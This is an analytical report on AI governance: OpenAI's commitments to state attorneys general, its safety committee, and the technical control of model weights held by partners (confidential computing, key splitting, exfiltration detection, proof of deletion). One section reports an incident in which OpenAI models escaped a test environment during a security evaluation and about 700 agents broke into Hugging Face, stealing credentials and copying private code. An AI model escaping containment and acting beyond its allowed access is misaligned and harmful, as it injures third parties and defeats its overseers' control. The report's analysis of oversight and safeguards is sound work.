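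In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring, and it made commitments to both in return. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed the commitments made to her in a statement of no objection. The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, which neither side can end without the other's written consent.

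Under both documents, directors of OpenAI's business may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The California memorandum also requires the business to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety, and to send the attorney general a copy. OpenAI has not published that contract.

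| Term in the California memorandum | What OpenAI must do | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | Let it order precautions, up to halting a release | Two formal requests to delay models, possibly before the memorandum |
| Changes to the committee's powers | Tell the attorney general in advance | None known |
| Corporate changes | Give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission, a cut in its own powers, or a move out of California | No such change known by September 2026 |
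| Second independent director | Appoint, within a year, another director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano, 9 September 2026 |
| Meetings | Make senior managers available every quarter and nonprofit directors twice a year | Not public |
| Disputes | Accept the authority of the San Francisco Superior Court | None known |

OpenAI does not have to tell California when a model crosses a capability threshold or is about to go on sale, and the attorney general cannot halt a release himself. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach. The attorney general could ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. He could also argue that OpenAI had obtained his consent to the restructuring with promises it did not keep, but a judge would probably be reluctant to undo it now that investors have relied on it. His case would be simplest if the committee ordered a halt and the business ignored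 it, because the breach would be obvious and the court order easy to write. If the committee never acts, he has only vaguer duties to enforce.

#### What the safety committee has done

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the business. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has since given some evidence against that view in his testimony at the Musk trial. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times" and had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back.

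Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that reviewed OpenAI's compliance term by term, found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed which models were involved or why the committee wanted more time. The coalition rated most of the commitments as met or presumably met, but had more doubts about open-ended ones, such as considering only the mission in safety decisions and giving the nonprofit enough staff. It found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any staff of its own. Outsiders can easily check an appointment with a deadline. OpenAI appointed the required second independent director about six weeks early, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page that still called this the bare minimum.

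A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, stealing credentials and copying private code. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs. A power to halt releases would not have helped, since the models were still in testing. The committee's approval right seems to cover development as well, but the committee can use it only if managers tell it what is happening.

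California's SB 53 also allows penalties against a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with the law. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is weaker than OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. It omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous capability level, and it mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. The critics have an interest in reading it harshly, but the difference suggests that a developer will promise less when breaking the promise could cost it money.

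#### California goes to court

After the restructuring, Jennings said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as quoted by Not For Private Gain. There was reason to doubt that either state would go to court, because a state may hesitate to sue an employer it wants to keep. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among his achievements in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and the memorandum refers to the thousands of jobs the company provides there.

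California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued the company, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accused OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety.

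It is unclear whether the lawsuit relies on the memorandum. Its main accusations do not depend on one, because a state can sue any company for deceiving the public or creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public safety). California could therefore bring similar claims against a developer that had never promised it anything. The memorandum may still help as evidence of what OpenAI knew and had agreed to do, and the regular meetings it requires may have helped Bonta's office decide what to ask for.

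## What changes once a partner holds a copy of the weights

Custody means physical possession of a usable copy of the weights, or of the keys that decrypt them. A change of custody doesn't change anyone's legal rights, but it determines who can act first and who has to go to court. Even a fast court order takes days or weeks, and a company with a working copy of a model can use it in the meantime.

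### What a copy was worth to Microsoft

When Microsoft received its copy of GPT-3 in 2020, Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would "retain autonomy to release our work ourselves", according to The Verge. OpenAI did keep that autonomy, but it could no longer withhold the model from Microsoft. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the whole model fits on a portable drive. The copy lost most of its value when OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023.

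In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Nadella said on the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that customers would be safe if OpenAI disappeared. He said Microsoft could keep serving the existing products, and could also "just do what we were doing in partnership ourselves". He described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", since it built the infrastructure and tools that OpenAI's models ran on. His earlier written statement, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), was more cautious and expressed confidence in Microsoft's product plans and its ability to keep innovating.

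Nadella also gave a good reason to doubt the larger claim when he said in the interview that "it's about the human capital of any organization". Microsoft was offering a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave, and hiring them would probably have let it continue OpenAI's research. Otherwise, it could have kept running the models it had, but building their successors would have been much harder.

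If a model can do much of the work of AI researchers, a partner that has the weights and enough chips can run thousands of copies and needs fewer human experts. A copy of the weights would therefore be worth far more at a milestone such as AGI than a copy of GPT-3 was in 2020, and the partner would have much more to gain by keeping it after its rights ended.

### Claude on government networks

Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. During its dispute with the Pentagon, officials argued that it might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the company could do this.

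Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or a contractor. After that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask. Axios reported that Anthropic said in its appeal that it had no "kill switch". A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the program cannot block anything. The company also cannot update Claude as it would ordinary software. It has to train a replacement model, which the department and its cloud providers test before using.

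Anthropic's remaining influence over the copy comes from how it trained the model. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company had trained Claude to refuse to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The copy keeps those refusals, but a skilled holder of the weights can weaken them with further training. A user who reaches Claude through a contractor's platform may not be able to.

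Having a copy of the weights also does not mean that a partner understands the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box".

Anthropic had no switch to disable the model, so it depended on the Pentagon to honor its two contractual limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A switch would have helped Anthropic enforce those limits, but it would also have made the Pentagon's fear of sabotage reasonable. A developer that wants to supply an army may have to give up the technical control it needs to enforce its conditions.

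### Who controls the machines and the keys

The main ways of hosting a model give the developer very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Who controls the keys | How the developer could stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, often on rented hardware | The developer | Switch off the model or close an account |
| Partner's cloud, such as OpenAI and Anthropic models on Amazon's | The partner | Not public | Ask the partner to switch off the model, or withhold the next one |
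| Partner's own product, such as Apple's Gemini-based models | The partner, and users on their devices | Not public | Much the same |
| Customer's isolated network, such as Claude on classified systems | The customer or its contractor | Not public, but Anthropic has no way to shut Claude down | It can only refuse to supply a replacement |
| Published weights | Anyone | Nobody needs a key | It cannot |

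Amazon sells access to models from two rival developers through a service called Bedrock. Amazon (2026) announced on 8 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was generally available there, and the service also offers Anthropic's Claude. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps each developer's models in a separate account. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, the developers cannot enter those accounts, so OpenAI has no access to the account where Amazon runs GPT-6 Astra.

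Amazon has restricted its own staff too. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes software that gives Amazon's operators no technical means of reaching customers' data. That is valuable to a bank that sends confidential documents to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic face the different risk that Amazon, a competitor, might copy their weights. They have not published the terms or technical measures that protect them against this.

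A developer can still make the host enforce some conditions. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers let Amazon offer their models only if Amazon's staff review customers' requests and the models' answers. The developers do not see this material. AWS has also had a setting that passes customers' data to the developer. It lists this setting as a requirement for certain models, though its European documentation now calls it a legacy setting. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Securosis, a security research firm, complained that Amazon was no longer a neutral intermediary between customers and developers. The complaint is fair, but a developer that cannot see customers' data has to trust the host to find and report misuse.

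Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on its own servers, called Private Cloud Compute. Apple therefore seems to run weights derived from Gemini on machines that Google does not control. The companies have not explained who controls access to the weights or what Apple must delete if the partnership ends.

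A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up all control over them. Amazon began offering the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 in February 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). Their developers could not have withheld the files from Amazon, because anyone could already download them.

### Encrypted weights and verified machines

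Encryption can let a partner store a model without being free to use it. The difficulty is that a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Brad Smith raised this problem when he discussed sending weights to G42. The usual response is confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It works in five steps:

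1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the partner the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.
2. The partner starts a server, and the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing one line of the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that the chipmaker built into it. This signed report is called an attestation.
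4. The developer's key server checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a program the developer has approved.
5. If both checks succeed, the key server sends the key in a form that only the protected area can open. The processor decrypts the weights there and lets only requests and answers pass in and out.

Allowing the weights to run only in an approved program can turn some contract terms into technical limits. If the program can answer questions but has no function for fine-tuning or exporting the model, the partner cannot do either. The program could also require a new key every 24 hours, so the developer could stop the model by withholding it. But no program can determine whether a use is lawful or a safeguard "appropriate", and an army would probably regard a daily key as a kill switch.

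AWS already gives some customers a simpler form of the control a developer would want over a partner that hosts its newest model. A business that fine-tunes a model on Bedrock can encrypt its version with its own key and withdraw Amazon's access to the key at any time.

### A key split three ways

A developer that holds the only key can cut off its partner at any time, and a partner that has invested $13 billion is unlikely to accept that. They could split the key among the developer, the investor and an independent custodian so that any two can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It treats the key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis and gives each party a different point on the line, so any two parties can redraw the line and find the key.

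Suppose the key is 42 and the line rises by 17 at each step. The developer gets the first point, 59, the investor the second, 76, and the custodian the third, 93. If the developer and the custodian combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 34 over two steps, or 17 per step. They subtract 17 from 59 and get 42. One share alone reveals nothing, because lines of different slopes can pass through the same point from any start. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which makes every key equally likely.)

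| Who agrees | What they can do | What the third party can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and investor | Run the model without an independent check | The custodian can object but not stop them |
| Developer and custodian | Run the model and keep it from the investor | The investor can sue |
| Investor and custodian | Run the model if the developer collapses or refuses | The developer can sue |
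| Only one party | Nothing | The other two can go ahead without it |

The parties can still decrypt the model if one of them refuses or loses its share. If two refuse, the model stays locked, and if two lose their shares, nobody can ever decrypt the encrypted file.

The three-way split can reduce both recklessness and deadlock. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a second key, that each party independently has a 5 percent chance of approving a disastrous use. The chance that at least two of the three approve is about 0.7 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single holder and 0.25 percent for two companies that must both agree. If each party instead has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable in an emergency, the three-way split fails about 0.7 percent of the time, compared with almost 10 percent when both companies are needed.

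A developer and its investor are not independent, because both profit from a release, and together they can act without the custodian. A safer design would require the custodian's share plus one of the other two. That would give the custodian a veto and make its honesty, competence and security much more important.

The method protects only the encrypted file. Once somebody decrypts the weights outside protected hardware, the decrypted copy works without any key, so changing the key or withholding a share has no effect on it. The developer usually has an unencrypted copy from the start because it trained the model. To bind the developer, the parties would have to train the model inside protected hardware or find a way to confirm that no unencrypted copy remained. The scheme also would not bind an investor that received an unencrypted copy under an earlier contract.

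No frontier developer is publicly known to have split a key with outsiders. Anthropic described an internal version of this in its May 2025 report on its stricter safeguards, under which two Anthropic employees must authorise access to the weights.

### Costs and missing evidence

Confidential computing has only slightly slowed the models that researchers have tested. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Marcin Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that it reduced the amount of text an Nvidia H100 chip could process by 4 to 8 percent, with smaller losses on larger workloads. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on running its models would need to spend roughly $300 million more to make up for a 6 percent loss.

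The Zurich tests used Llama 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights. A model with 1 trillion weights needs many chips, and the traffic between them needs protection too. Nvidia added encrypted links between chips only in its later Blackwell generation. Training is even harder to protect, because thousands of chips exchange data for months and engineers often need to examine what went wrong.

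*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for protecting both model weights and customers' data. It describes principles and risks but does not report a test on a frontier model. Google already sells Gemini for use in customers' own buildings, including on isolated networks, with Nvidia's confidential computing. This shows that a leading developer will rely on the method for a valuable model, but not that the method would stop a customer with the money and motive to extract the weights.

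The most serious doubt concerns physical access. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that someone who can handle a server's hardware may be able to defeat current processors' protections and forge the proof that a machine is trustworthy. Chipmakers generally do not promise that their processors will resist such attacks. A cloud company trying to keep out hackers can reasonably accept this, but a partner that owns the building has unlimited physical access to the servers.

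*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, proposes putting AI chips in enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering. This would address the right problem, but it still needs years of engineering and testing against skilled attackers.

Someone could also hide stolen information in a model's ordinary answers, which have to leave the protected area. Roy Rinberg and colleagues tested a defence in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). Their system recomputes answers and flags those the model was unlikely to have produced. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, they estimated that the system would slow such a theft more than 200-fold. The system does not stop a partner from using honest answers to train a model of its own.

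### Proving that a copy is gone

A contract can require a partner to delete the weights when its rights end. The partner can let an inspector watch it erase a disk, but the inspector cannot know whether other copies remain on backups, test servers or engineers' machines. Access logs help if they are complete, but the partner usually controls them. The parties would also have to decide whether fine-tuned versions and smaller models trained on the original's outputs count as copies.

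Computer scientists can prove erasure on a single small device. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed filling all of a device's memory with random data and then asking for the data back. A device with exactly 1 gigabyte of memory that returns 1 gigabyte of random data has no room left for its old contents. The proof fails if the device can send its contents elsewhere first. A cloud company has millions of disks, so no inspector could fill them all at once.

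A better approach is to delete the key. If every copy of the weights outside protected hardware is encrypted, destroying all copies of the key makes those files useless, including forgotten backups. With the three-way split, the custodian and the developer could do this by destroying their two shares, as long as nobody had kept the rebuilt key. This only works if the parties encrypted the weights before the partner received them, because encrypting a model later doesn't affect unencrypted copies that already exist.

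Regulators mostly rely on sworn statements to verify deletion. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with users' pictures, and to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. A false statement can send someone to prison, which is a real deterrent. It works best when several employees know the truth and one might report it, and worst when a few people can secretly keep a copy and use it only inside the company.

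### Why a partner may comply anyway

A partner that could keep a forbidden copy of the weights may still delete it to keep receiving the developer's new models. Suppose each new model is worth 10 to the partner when it arrives, and the partner now values each future model at 80 percent of the one before. The future models are then worth 8 + 6.4 + 5.12 and so on, or 40 in total. If keeping the copy would gain the partner 25 but end the partnership, the partner does better to delete it.

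The result changes if the partner learns to build models worth 7 to it. It would then lose only 3 each time it went without the developer's model, or 12 in total, so it would gain by breaking the agreement. It would also gain if only one more model were due under the contract, since that model is worth 8. Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI may weaken for both reasons, because it has been free to pursue AGI on its own since October 2025 and its announced licence ends in 2032.

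The developer can also depend on the partner. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers for years, so it could not easily have punished Microsoft for a breach by withholding its next model. OpenAI now has other cloud suppliers, including Amazon, which makes a threat to withhold models more credible.

Partner companies have depended on the developer for the next model because each one has soon made the last obsolete. That dependence may end at a capability milestone, if a copy is good enough to help its holder build a successor. The developer would then have to rely on keys and protected machines it had put in place before handing over the weights.
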